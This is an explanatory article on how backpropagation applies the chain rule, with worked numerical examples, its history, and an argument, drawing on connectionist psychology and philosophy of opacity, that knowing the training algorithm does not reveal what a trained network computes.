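# Backpropagation and what it leaves unexplained about trained neural networks

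## How backpropagation applies the chain rule

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes, for every adjustable number in a neural network, how the network's error would change if that number changed slightly. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a guess at what the photograph shows. To set the adjustable numbers in those steps, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, uses backpropagation to work out which way to move each number, moves them all a little, and repeats the process. According to *Backpropagation & Automatic Differentiation* (2022), a set of University of Toronto course slides, the overwhelming majority of neural networks get their numbers this way.

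Backpropagation uses the chain rule from a first calculus course, and the full procedure fits on a page. The procedure itself is undisputed, but people disagree about whether knowing it amounts to understanding the networks trained with it.

### Units, weights and loss

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function to produce a single number, its activation. The function can't be a straight line, because stacking straight-line functions only produces another straight-line function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns anything else into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Most units also add a constant, the bias, to the total. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made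 the algorithm famous, treats the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. With that convention, all the numbers that training adjusts are called weights, or parameters.

The bottom layer of a network holds the input, the top layer produces the output, and the layers in between contain hidden units. The hidden units make training difficult because the training examples specify the correct output for each input, but not what each hidden unit should produce.

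The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. For one example with output y and target t, a simple choice is half the squared difference, L = ½(y − t)², where the ½ cancels the 2 produced by differentiating the square. For a whole dataset, the loss is the sum or average over the examples.

Hold the data fixed, and the loss depends on the weights alone. The partial derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight w changes and the others stay put. If ∂L/∂w = 12, then raising w by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.012. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives, one for each weight. Gradient descent is the rule that uses it: subtract from every weight a small multiple of its own partial derivative,

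w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Weights whose increase would raise the loss go down, weights whose increase would lower it go up, and the ones that matter most at that moment move furthest. Then the computer repeats the whole thing, often millions of times.

Gradient descent requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. One way to estimate it is to change one weight slightly, rerun the network, record the change in the loss, and repeat for each weight. A network with a billion weights would then need a billion and one runs for a single step of gradient descent. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with only as much computation as a few runs.

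### The chain rule along one path and along several

Suppose a quantity u influences v, and v influences a result r, and there is no other connection between u and r. If v rises by 3 for each unit that u rises, and r rises by 2 for each unit that v rises, then r rises by 6 for each unit of u. In symbols,

dr/du = dr/dv · dv/du

and a longer chain just has more factors.

Now let u influence r by two routes, through p and through q. The contributions of the two routes add:

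dr/du = ∂r/∂p · dp/du + ∂r/∂q · dq/du

In *Yet another backpropagation tutorial* (2020), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a short argument for why the formula holds. If u shifts by a tiny amount δ, then p shifts by about δ · dp/du and q by about δ · dq/du. When two inputs of a smooth function both shift by tiny amounts, its output changes by the sum of the changes each shift would cause alone, apart from terms of order δ², which vanish faster than δ does. Adding the two changes and dividing by δ gives the formula.

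In Barak's example, p = u³, q = u + u and r = p · q. At u = 5, the forward pass gives p = 125, q = 10 and r = 1,250. Since r is a product, its derivative with respect to p is q, which is 10, and its derivative with respect to q is p, which is 125. The derivative of p with respect to u is 3u² = 75, and that of q is 2. By the chain rule, dr/du = 10 × 75 + 125 × 2 = 1,000. Differentiating r = 2u⁴ directly gives 8u³, which is also 1,000 at u = 5.

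For a larger web of quantities, the chain rule has two equivalent forms. The global form multiplies the derivatives along each path from u to r and adds up the products. The local form uses only the quantities that u feeds directly. It multiplies the derivative of r with respect to each of these quantities by that quantity's derivative with respect to u, then adds up the products. Anyone who already has the derivatives of r with respect to these quantities can therefore get the derivative of r with respect to u from one short sum, without tracing any path all the way to r.

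### The backward pass through a layered network

Write wⱼᵢ for the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j in the layer above. Unit j first forms its total input zⱼ and then its activation hⱼ:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ hᵢ

hⱼ = g(zⱼ)

Here g is the fixed function, such as ReLU. The forward pass applies these two lines layer by layer from the input to the output, then computes the loss. It keeps every zⱼ and hⱼ in memory because the backward pass uses them.

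The backward pass starts at the top. With the squared loss, the derivative with respect to output yₖ is simply how far that output overshoots its target:

∂L/∂yₖ = yₖ − tₖ

The next move goes from a unit's activation to its total input. Only one path connects them, through g, so the one-path rule applies:

∂L/∂zⱼ = ∂L/∂hⱼ · g′(zⱼ)

Textbooks call this number the unit's error signal and write it δⱼ, which is unrelated to the tiny shift δ above. For ReLU, the slope g′ is 1 where the total input is positive and 0 where it is negative, so the signal either passes through unchanged or stops. At exactly zero, ReLU has a corner and no slope, so software assigns one by convention.

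From the total input to the weights is easier still. In the sum for zⱼ, the weight wⱼᵢ appears once, multiplied by hᵢ, and therefore

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · hᵢ

Each weight's derivative is thus the activation at the lower end of its connection multiplied by the error signal at the upper end.

That leaves the layer below. Unit i feeds every unit j above it, so the several-path rule applies, with one term for each connection:

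∂L/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ

This sum is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations one layer down. The backward pass began this step with the corresponding derivative for the layer above, so it can return to the rule for g and repeat the process until it reaches the input, which completes the algorithm.

The forward and backward passes use the same weights in opposite directions. In the University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives*, Iain Murray and Arno Onken (2019) write the layer rules with matrices. The forward pass multiplies the vector of activations by the weight matrix W, and the backward pass multiplies the vector of error signals by the transpose of W. Both passes can therefore use the same fast matrix multiplication routines, which chip makers and library developers have worked hard to optimise. Murray and Onken once compared plain code for a matrix operation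 with an optimised library and found the library about fifty times faster.

### One training step with numbers

The smallest network that shows every rule has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

h = ReLU(w₁·x), y = w₂·h, L = ½(y − t)²

In this example, the input is x = 2, the target is t = 1, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. The table shows the forward pass in the middle column, read from top to bottom, and the backward pass in the right-hand column, read from bottom to top.

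| Quantity | Value | Derivative of L with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| z = w₁·x | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| y = w₂·h | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| L = ½(y − t)² | ½ × 2² = 2 | 1 |

The output is 3 but should be 1, so the loss is 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to y is also 2. Moving back to h multiplies this by w₂ = 3, which gives 6, and the ReLU passes the 6 back unchanged because z is positive. The gradient for each weight is the derivative at the node it feeds into times the value it multiplies. For w₂ that is 2 × h = 2, and for w₁ it is 6 × x = 12.

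We can check the 12 by changing w₁ slightly and rerunning the network. If w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.501, h becomes 1.002, y becomes 3.006, and the loss rises from 2 to about 2.01202. Dividing the 0.01202 increase in loss by the 0.001 increase in w₁ gives about 12.02. Programmers use this comparison to test gradient code, though it is too slow for training.

Gradient descent with step size 0.01 then moves w₁ to 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 and w₂ to 3 − 0.02 = 2.98. With the new weights, the output is about 2.26 and the loss is about 0.80, down from 2.

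If the slopes had stayed constant over the whole step, the loss would have fallen slightly more, by 0.01 × (12² + 2²) = 1.48, to 0.52. But the slopes change as the weights move. The gradient is exact at the point where it is computed and approximate everywhere else, which is why training takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### What "just the chain rule" omits

People who have seen this derivation often call backpropagation "just the chain rule". In *Backprop is not just the chain rule*, the computer scientist Tim Vieira agrees that this is basically true but objects that it omits what makes the method usable. The chain rule determines the derivatives, but not the order in which to compute them or which intermediate results to keep.

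Vieira gives the example of a function that contains the expression exp(x) + exp(x)² twice, once inside an exponential and once inside a sine. An efficient program computes exp(x) once, reuses it to get the square, and stores the sum for use in both places. The method taught in calculus class works on the formula written out in full, so it differentiates each copy of the expression separately. Backpropagation works on the program, including its stored values, and produces a program for the derivative that has the same structure as the original.

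This waste is trivial in a two-line formula, but it grows when a function is applied repeatedly to its own output. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) shows this with the rule that takes a number l to 4l(1 − l), starting from a value x. After three applications, the derivative with respect to x, written out and simplified, is a polynomial with eight terms, and each further application doubles the number of terms. If the intermediate values are available, each application contributes only one multiplier, 4(1 − 2l). For x = 0.2, the three multipliers are 2.4, −1.12 and about −3.37. Their product is about 9.07, which matches the value of the eight-term polynomial.

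Neural networks are an extreme case of repetition because every unit's activation goes to many units above it. For example, a network might have one input, one output and five hidden layers of 100 units each, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. A path from input to output passes through one unit in each hidden layer, so there are 100⁵, or ten billion, paths. Even the derivative for a single weight in the bottom layer is a sum over 100⁴, or a hundred million, paths. Yet the network has only 100 + 4 × 10,000 + 100 = 40,200 connections.

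The backward pass computes the full sum over paths while visiting each connection only once. The distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), makes this possible. All the paths that run upward from a given hidden unit share whatever lies below that unit, so the backward pass first adds up everything above the unit, stores the total as one number (the error signal), and passes it to the layer below. Andreas Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, notes that for computations in general, the effort of the path-by-path formula typically grows exponentially with the depth of the computation, while the backward recurrence needs one term per link.

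*On the Equivalence of Automatic and Symbolic Differentiation* (2019) disputes Vieira's contrast between backpropagation and symbolic differentiation, the rule-by-rule manipulation of formulas. It argues that symbolic differentiation performs the same operations as the backward pass, and that the supposed explosion in the size of the formulas is a myth. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Baydin and colleagues themselves attribute the explosion to "careless" symbolic differentiation. A symbolic method that names each shared expression avoids the explosion by storing and reusing intermediate results, the same feature Vieira credits to backpropagation. Neither side claims that backpropagation contains any calculus beyond the chain rule.

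Vieira also derives the backward pass in a second way, which gives the error signals a meaning of their own. This derivation treats each line of the program as a constraint, such as "c must equal a + b", and optimises the final result subject to all the constraints at once. It uses the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches one extra number to each constraint. Economists read these numbers as prices, the amount the final result would gain if a constraint were relaxed slightly. Solving for the multipliers gives the backward recurrence, term for term. One sweep is enough because no quantity in the program depends on itself, so the equations for the multipliers can be solved one at a time. If the program had loops of mutual dependence, one would have to solve all the equations together, and the computation required would grow in proportion to n³ instead of n.

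### Forward and reverse accumulation

Reuse is also possible when carrying derivatives forward, in the same direction as the computation. Researchers call this forward accumulation, or forward mode, and the backward version reverse accumulation.

Forward accumulation on the small network above starts with one weight, such as w₁, and computes how fast each later quantity changes with it. The total input changes at rate x = 2, and the ReLU passes this rate on to h unchanged. The output then changes at rate 3 × 2 = 6, and the loss at rate 2 × 6 = 12. This is the correct derivative for w₁, but finding the one for w₂ takes another full sweep. Reverse accumulation starts from the loss and finds both derivatives in one sweep, reusing the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is 2.

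Which method takes less computation depends on the number of inputs and outputs. Forward accumulation needs one sweep for each input, and reverse accumulation needs one for each output. In training, the inputs here are the weights, of which there may be billions, and the output is the loss, a single number, so reverse accumulation needs only one sweep. For a problem with one input and a thousand outputs, forward accumulation would need fewer sweeps. The two can also be combined, but *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) notes that finding the best combination for a given program is NP-complete, which in practice means that no one knows a fast method that always succeeds.

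A theorem stands behind the low cost. For any function f that returns one number and consists of elementary steps from a fixed list (additions, multiplications, sines and so on), the number of operations needed for the whole gradient satisfies

cost(∇f) ≤ ω · cost(f)

where ω is a small constant that does not depend on how many inputs f has. Griewank calls this the cheap gradient principle. The proof is almost bookkeeping. Every elementary step in the forward pass gives rise to one corresponding step in the backward pass, and each backward step costs at most some fixed multiple of its forward partner, so the totals stand in the same relation. How large is the constant? For programs made of additions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications, it is 3. The forward pass computes a product a·b with one multiplication. The backward pass needs two more, one to send a signal to a and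 one to send a signal to b. Barak mentions that Volker Strassen and Walter Baur proved this bound in 1983, in a study of how many arithmetic operations a gradient requires, and so discovered backpropagation independently on the way to a theorem.

The forward pass of the five-layer network takes 40,200 multiplications, one per connection. Sending error signals backward takes about as many, and computing the derivatives with respect to the weights takes as many again.

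The guaranteed constant is larger when more kinds of elementary step are allowed. Baydin and colleagues give it as below 6, and typically between 2 and 3. They also timed the methods on a formula from the physics of mixed fluids, which works with any number of variables. With 50 variables, reverse accumulation took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula once, forward accumulation 7.69 times, and numerical nudging 28.63 times. With one variable, nudging was the fastest and reverse accumulation the slowest. The advantage of reverse accumulation comes entirely from having many inputs, and 50 is very few compared with the number of weights in a neural network. Murray and Onken put the speed-up at a factor of millions for a network with millions of weights.

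The theorem covers only functions with one output. Griewank points out that no similar principle holds for functions with many outputs, because the table of all their derivatives can contain far more numbers than the function takes operations to compute. The theorem applies to training because someone has reduced the network's performance to a single number, the loss.

Reverse accumulation saves time but needs more memory than forward accumulation. A program that only runs the network forward can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Backpropagation must store them or be able to recover them, because the weight rule δⱼ · hᵢ uses hᵢ and the slope g′(zⱼ) uses zⱼ, and the backward pass needs these values in reverse order. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass. The usual remedy is checkpointing, which stores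 the activations of only some layers and recomputes the rest from the nearest stored layer when the backward pass needs them. Griewank reports that with a good schedule, the extra memory and the extra time both grow only with the logarithm of the length of the computation.

### A method that people kept inventing

Yuxi Liu's *The Backstory of Backpropagation* traces the chain rule to a manuscript Leibniz wrote in November 1676. An efficient backward pass came almost three centuries later, when a surprising number of people derived it within about twenty years. Control theorists, who compute how to steer rockets and chemical plants, were already using a continuous-time version in the 1950s and early 1960s. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks called perceptrons, used the phrase "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in 1962 for a different and much cruder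 method. He knew what his output units should produce but had no way of knowing this for his hidden units, so he used rules of thumb. His units also switched abruptly between 0 and 1, so they had no useful slope to multiply by.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, told Griewank that he had the idea one afternoon in 1970 in a Copenhagen park. His master's thesis was about rounding errors, not learning. A computer makes a tiny error at each step of a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each error disturbs the final result. That depends on the derivative of the final result with respect to the step's value, which is what the backward pass computes. Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients. He published part of the work in English only in 1976, and it drew little response.

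Paul Werbos came to the method through his interest in learning. According to Liu, he had it in 1971, was rejected wherever he tried to publish it, and published a version for neural networks around 1982. His 1974 doctoral thesis contains a formal statement of the method. Griewank rediscovered the backward pass in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation, the family of methods that includes backpropagation, "one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

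In their October 1986 *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants of the procedure independently. Their main contribution was to show what it could do with hidden units. In one experiment, a network learned facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship such as "has-aunt", it had to turn on the unit for the right relative. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network also answered the other four correctly. When the researchers looked at the weights leading into the first hidden layer, they found one unit that mostly separated the English people from the Italians, another that tracked a person's generation, and another that tracked the branch of the family. The input gave each person a separate unit and contained none of these categories.

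Credit for backpropagation is still disputed. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber traces the method to Linnainmaa in *Who invented backpropagation?*. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, wrote during a public quarrel reported by Synced (2020) that press claims that he invented it were "completely wrong".

### Backpropagation and the optimiser

Strictly speaking, backpropagation is the computation of the gradient, though people often use the word for the whole process of training a network. A separate procedure, the optimiser, uses the gradient to update the weights. Training code keeps these two steps separate. In Barak's tutorial, one line runs the backward pass and stores a derivative for each weight, and a later line subtracts the step size times that derivative from the weight. One can replace the update line without changing the backward pass.

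The 1986 paper described two optimisers, plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. Momentum adds to each gradient step a fraction of the weight's previous change, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction moves faster. On the small network above, with step size 0.01, both optimisers take the same first step because there is no earlier change to add. At the new weights, backpropagation gives derivatives of about 7.54 for w₁ and 0.96 for w₂. Both optimisers use these derivatives for the second step, but plain gradient descent reduces the loss from 0.80 to about 0.33, while momentum with a fraction of 0.9 reduces it to about 0.013.

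A poorly chosen step size can stall training permanently even when the gradient is correct. Suppose the first step from the starting weights has size 0.1 instead of 0.01. Then w₁ moves by 1.2 and lands at −0.7. The hidden unit's total input becomes −1.4, the ReLU turns it into zero, and the output is 0. The loss falls to 0.5, but the ReLU's slope is zero there, so the derivative for w₁ is zero. The derivative for w₂ is also zero, because h is zero. With this single training example, neither weight will change again. Backpropagation gave the correct derivatives both before and after the step.

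Optimisers differ in how much data they use for each update. The 1986 experiments added up the gradient over all training cases before changing the weights. Stochastic gradient descent takes the examples in random order and changes the weights after each one or, more commonly, after each small batch. More elaborate methods give every weight its own step size, or use second derivatives to estimate how the gradient will change. These methods also get their gradients from backpropagation, according to the University of Toronto slides.

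The starting weights also matter. If two hidden units in the same layer begin with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they produce identical activations, receive identical error signals, and change identically throughout training, so the pair can compute nothing that a single unit couldn't. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this by starting from small random weights, and practitioners still do. A number called the seed fixes these weights and the random order of the data so that someone else can repeat a run. Before the first gradient is computed, a person must also choose the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the data, the loss, and the optimiser and its settings. These choices and the seed make up the training recipe, and backpropagation is the same in every recipe that uses it.

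### Any differentiable program

Backpropagation also works on programs other than neural networks. The derivation assumed only that each step is an elementary operation with a known derivative and that later steps depend on earlier ones, so it applies to any program that computes a number this way. Baydin and colleagues stress that the program may contain loops, branches and recursion. Running it on a particular input produces a list of the operations it carried out, and the backward pass works through that list in reverse. Vieira is more cautious and asks that the choice of branch not depend on the input. This caution is reasonable because, if a tiny change in the input would send the program down a different branch, the result may jump, and the derivative of the branch taken would not reflect that jump.

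Weather forecasters and oceanographers were among the first heavy users of reverse-mode differentiation. They run a simulation of the atmosphere or the sea, compare it with measurements, and send derivatives of the mismatch backward through the simulation to correct their estimate of its starting state. Engineers use the same method to improve the shape of a part, and animators use it to adjust a character's motion. *Basic Parameter Estimation, Reverse-Mode AD, and Inverse Problems* (Chris Rackauckas, 2020) treats training neural networks and fitting scientific models as cases of the same problem, which is finding the parameters that make a model fit data.

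The backward pass works the same way on an ocean model as on a neural network, because it uses only local derivatives and stored values, not information about what the program is meant to do. Each line of an ocean model represents physics that a person wrote down, and its parameters have names such as viscosity or salinity. A neural network is made up of multiplications, additions and ReLUs, with parameters identified by row and column numbers.

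## What the algorithm explains and what it leaves out

People who ask how a trained network works may want to know why training reduced the loss, why a certain weight ended up where it did, what the finished network does with its inputs, or whether it will keep doing that when the inputs change. Backpropagation helps explain the first two but not the last two.

| Question | What backpropagation contributes |
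|---|---|
| Why did the loss fall? | A nearly complete answer for one small step, and part of an answer for a whole run |
| Why did this weight move? | The exact derivative behind every move, which the optimiser turns into a change |
| What function did the network learn? | Nothing |
| By what internal steps does the network compute it? | Nothing |
| Why this function and these steps, when others fit the data equally well? | The direction of each step from the starting weights, but no reason why the route ends where it does |
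| What will the network do on new inputs? | Nothing, because the loss covers only the training data |

For one small step, the gradient predicts the fall in the loss almost exactly. It explains less about a long training run, because repeatedly moving downhill doesn't guarantee reaching a good solution. The small network in the last section got stuck after a single step that was too large, even though its gradient was correct.

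The derivatives and the optimiser's rule completely explain each change to a single weight. The derivatives from different training examples add up, so an engineer could in principle record how much every example contributed to every change in every weight. That record would be a complete history of each weight, but it wouldn't show what the weight does in the finished network.

A function specifies the output for each input, and an algorithm is a way of computing that output. Long multiplication and repeated addition are different algorithms for the same function. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output for any input, but this is weaker than knowing what the function is, because each run gives the output for one input and no basis for predicting the output for another.

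Backpropagation helped to produce both a network that reads chest X-rays and a network that plays chess, so it can't by itself explain why one finds tumours and the other finds checkmates. Much of that difference comes from the data, but two networks can also differ when their data, loss and architecture are all the same.

### Two networks that compute XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. It was the simplest problem that Rosenblatt's perceptron could not solve. The psychologist James McClelland, who worked with Rumelhart, recounts in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science* (2009) that Rumelhart's desktop computer had not solved XOR after several hours of backpropagation, and Rumelhart concluded that the algorithm didn't work. About a year later, he left a faster computer running overnight and found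 the problem solved in the morning.

A low loss in the morning shows that the network fits the four cases. It leaves open which of many possible networks is sitting in the computer. Here are two candidates, each with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| x₁, x₂ | Target | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
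| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | none | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Networks A and B both fit all four cases exactly, so the overshoot y − t is zero every time. Every derivative in the backward pass has that overshoot as a factor, so the whole gradient is zero for both networks. Gradient descent that starts at either set of weights stays there, and the gradient doesn't distinguish A from B.

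The two networks still compute different functions. Network A adds its inputs, and its output rises with the sum until the sum reaches 1, then falls. Network B outputs the distance between its inputs. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the networks agree along the whole edge of that square and disagree everywhere inside it, by twice the distance to the nearest edge. The gap is widest in the middle, where A gives 1 and B gives 0. They also diverge outside the square. At (2, 2), for example, A gives −2 and B gives 0.

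Neither network's answer in the middle is wrong, because XOR is defined only for zeros and ones. Someone who feeds in only those values wouldn't notice the difference, but it matters when the inputs come from, say, a pair of sensors with readings in between.

The function doesn't fix the algorithm either. Take a third network of the same shape, with a constant added at the output:

C = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 1

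Networks B and C give the same output everywhere in the square. But if we switch off the second hidden unit in each, B gets one of the four XOR cases wrong and C gets three wrong. The computation is distributed differently among the hidden units in the two networks, and we couldn't discover this by comparing their outputs on the square.

Backpropagation can tell A from B if it is run on the finished networks. At the point (0.6, 0.3), a backward pass from the output to the inputs gives a derivative with respect to x₂ of 1 for A and −1 for B, so raising x₂ pushes the two outputs in opposite directions. Researchers do use backpropagation in this way to examine finished networks. But the backward pass is then measuring a particular set of weights, and the derivatives differ because A and B have different weights.

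One can write A, B and C by hand, so the example proves only that the training data and a zero gradient do not determine the choice among them. Experiments are needed to measure how far apart real training runs end up when they differ only in their seed, and a later section discusses this question.

### Being able to reproduce a network

The strongest objection to these points is that nobody claimed backpropagation alone produced the network. The full training recipe determines every weight, and anyone who has it can run the training again and get the same network, provided the hardware rounds exactly the same way. On this view, we know the complete cause, so it is unclear what could be missing.

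The psychologist Christopher Green (2001) strengthens this reply in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, where he argues that running a network is a mathematical derivation. The result follows logically from the program, even if running the program is the only practical way to find it.

The axioms of arithmetic determine whether any given 300-digit number is prime, but a person can know the axioms perfectly and have no idea whether it is. Similarly, a recipe that leads to network A determines that A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, but nobody learns this by reading the recipe. Running the recipe yields nine numbers (four weights from inputs to hidden units, two from hidden units to the output, and three biases), and someone must then analyze those numbers to discover that only the sum matters. With nine numbers the analysis takes a minute or so,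 but it is a separate step that training does not include.

Suppose one person has the full recipe for A and a computer, and another has no computer but knows that the output rises with the sum of the inputs up to 1 and then falls at the same rate. Both can work out the output for the input (0.3, 0.7). But if they are asked whether *any* input between 0 and 1 could push the output above 1, the second person can immediately say no, while the first can only keep trying inputs. Both people have a useful ability, but the objection concerns the first person's ability to reproduce the network, when the question was about the second person's ability to say what it does.

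*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the companion website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that knowledge of weights, activations and gradient descent is too low-level to explain what happens inside an AI. It compares this knowledge to the laws of physics, which would in principle let someone calculate exactly how a car's differential behaves. But a lecture on quantum fields wouldn't help a person who asks how a differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, because that person wants to know how the gears work.

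The page contrasts trained networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could say what every number in it meant. The contrast is probably a bit too clean, since programmers of large systems are regularly surprised by their own code, but it does show why the reproducibility objection sounds so natural. People who write a program by hand know what its parts are for because they put each one in for a reason. With a trained network, someone can know how it was produced and still not know what its parts do.

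### How a trait arose and how it works

Biologists have long made this separation. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished ultimate causes, the history that explains why a species has a trait, from proximate causes, the mechanisms that make the trait work in a living animal. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts that pump, but it does not describe how the valves work. William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood by dissecting animals, tying off vessels and estimating how much blood the heart moves. He published his account in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

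The evolution of eyes is a closer parallel to the XOR example. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately. In a vertebrate, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. Natural selection produced both arrangements, so you have to examine an animal's eye to find out which one it has.

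Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares language models to a tomato plant. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, he describes putting a seed in the ground, watering it and weeding around it, and then asks "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" The gardener knows how to grow tomatoes reliably, but that knowledge doesn't explain how the plant works.

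These comparisons have limits. Evolution left patchy records and nobody can rerun it, whereas engineers can log every weight at every training step and repeat the run with one thing changed. Gradient descent also calculates the direction of each step, while mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. A network's training history might therefore reveal more about how it works than a species' history reveals about its anatomy, but researchers still have to show how to infer a network's workings from its history.

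### A dispute among psychologists

Psychologists encountered this problem in the late 1980s, when they began building models of human abilities, called connectionist networks, with backpropagation. Reading aloud became the main test. English spelling follows rules, which let people pronounce invented words such as "zint", but it also has exceptions such as "pint". According to the established theory, readers use two routes, a mental store of known words and a set of spelling rules. Max Coltheart, who defended this theory, claimed that no single procedure could handle both invented words and exceptions.

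Mark Seidenberg and McClelland answered in 1989 with a three-layer network that, they argued, read aloud by a single route. It fitted a wide range of data, but critics then tested it on invented words. McClelland recounts that its pronunciations followed the spelling rules only about 60% of the time, while people reach about 95% on some sets of such words. The problem was how the network coded letters and sounds, and a later network with better coding matched human readers.

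The dispute could not end there, because a network that reads both regular and exception words might have two routes inside it. David Plaut and McClelland considered this possibility in 1993 for a successor to the first network. Training might have turned some hidden units into a store for exception words and left the rest to handle the rules. Although they had designed the network, picked the words and run the training, they still had to study the finished network to find out. They found no sign of hidden units that served only exception words.

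In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart distinguishes network architecture from functional architecture. The network architecture is the layout of units and connections, which the modeller chooses and therefore knows. The functional architecture is how the network is organised to do the task, such as whether it uses one route or two. It develops through backpropagation and can be very hard to discover in a large network. Psychologists want to know the functional architecture, which building a network that reads does not by itself reveal.

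Coltheart was not convinced by the search for a second route either. The network had 100 hidden units, and its training list of about 3,000 words included some 700 exceptions, so it could not have given each exception its own unit. The number 100 was arbitrary, and more hidden units might have changed the result. The starting weights were arbitrary too. Coltheart pointed out that if several sets of weights solve a task, the set that training finds may depend on the starting weights, and that starting from small random weights might put some solutions out of reach. He was enthusiastic instead about networks that a theorist wires by hand.

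Michael McCloskey made the complaint in its general form in *Networks and Theories* (1991). He argued that a network that reproduces a human ability is neither a theory of that ability nor a simulation of a theory, though it may help people develop one. According to Green, he suggested that scientists could use networks as they use animals, as stand-ins in experiments they couldn't run on people.

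In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green agrees that a network can make correct predictions without explaining anything, but rejects the proposal to treat networks like animal models. Researchers expect results from rats to carry over to humans because rats share much of our physiology and ancestry, and networks share neither. Green illustrates the complaint with an imaginary historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict political uprisings from data on the economy, public morale and popular ideas. The network predicts the uprisings correctly, but Green says the historian has learned almost nothing about revolutions, and certainly not that they have 72 parts. The simulation would add to knowledge only if somebody could interpret the network's internal activity.

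Two years after McCloskey, Seidenberg (1993) took a more hopeful view in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, arguing that researchers can use a network merely to implement a theory they already have, but that connectionism can also supply a small set of general principles that apply across many domains. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, explains the argument in more detail. A descriptive theory summarises the findings about one task, while an explanatory theory derives them from principles that have support elsewhere, together with facts about the particular domain. For reading, the principles would be those of learning in networks, and the facts would be the patterns of English spelling. Some of Seidenberg's claims about reading followed from the principles before anyone built a model, and others emerged only from working with the model.

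This locates the theory in the conditions of learning rather than in the weights. That is a real answer to McCloskey, but it needs evidence that the principles produce the behaviour. Goldsmith, who insists that theories come from scientists and not from models, describes a case where researchers gathered such evidence. Plaut and Tim Shallice were studying a network model of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage confuse words that look alike and also words with related meanings. They varied the definition of the task, the architecture, the training procedure and the way they scored the network. After simulated damage, the same mixture of errors kept appearing. In all the versions, training had led the units to settle into stable patterns of activity that corresponded to word meanings.

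That result is about the best the early debate produced, and it came from experiments on many trained networks. Backpropagation had trained them, but the explanation lay in the stable patterns. McClelland later accepted McCloskey's complaint that such models are not transparent. He advised treating them as "targets of investigation in their own right" and using more mathematical analysis.

The psychologists wanted to learn about people, so even if they had fully understood a network, they would still have had to ask whether people read in the same way. McClelland insists that a model can fit all the available data perfectly and still get the human process wrong. When the network itself is the thing to explain, this difficulty disappears and Green's objection about rats no longer applies. His other demand, for an interpretation of the internal activity, still applies fully.

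### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers have tried to define more precisely what is missing when someone can run a system but not understand it. Paul Humphreys (2009), writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowing its results. He called it *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this.

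On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person trying to follow it. Network A is opaque to a reader who has just seen its nine weights and stops being opaque a minute later, though the network itself has not changed. A network with a billion weights is currently opaque to everyone, and people disagree about whether it is essentially opaque.

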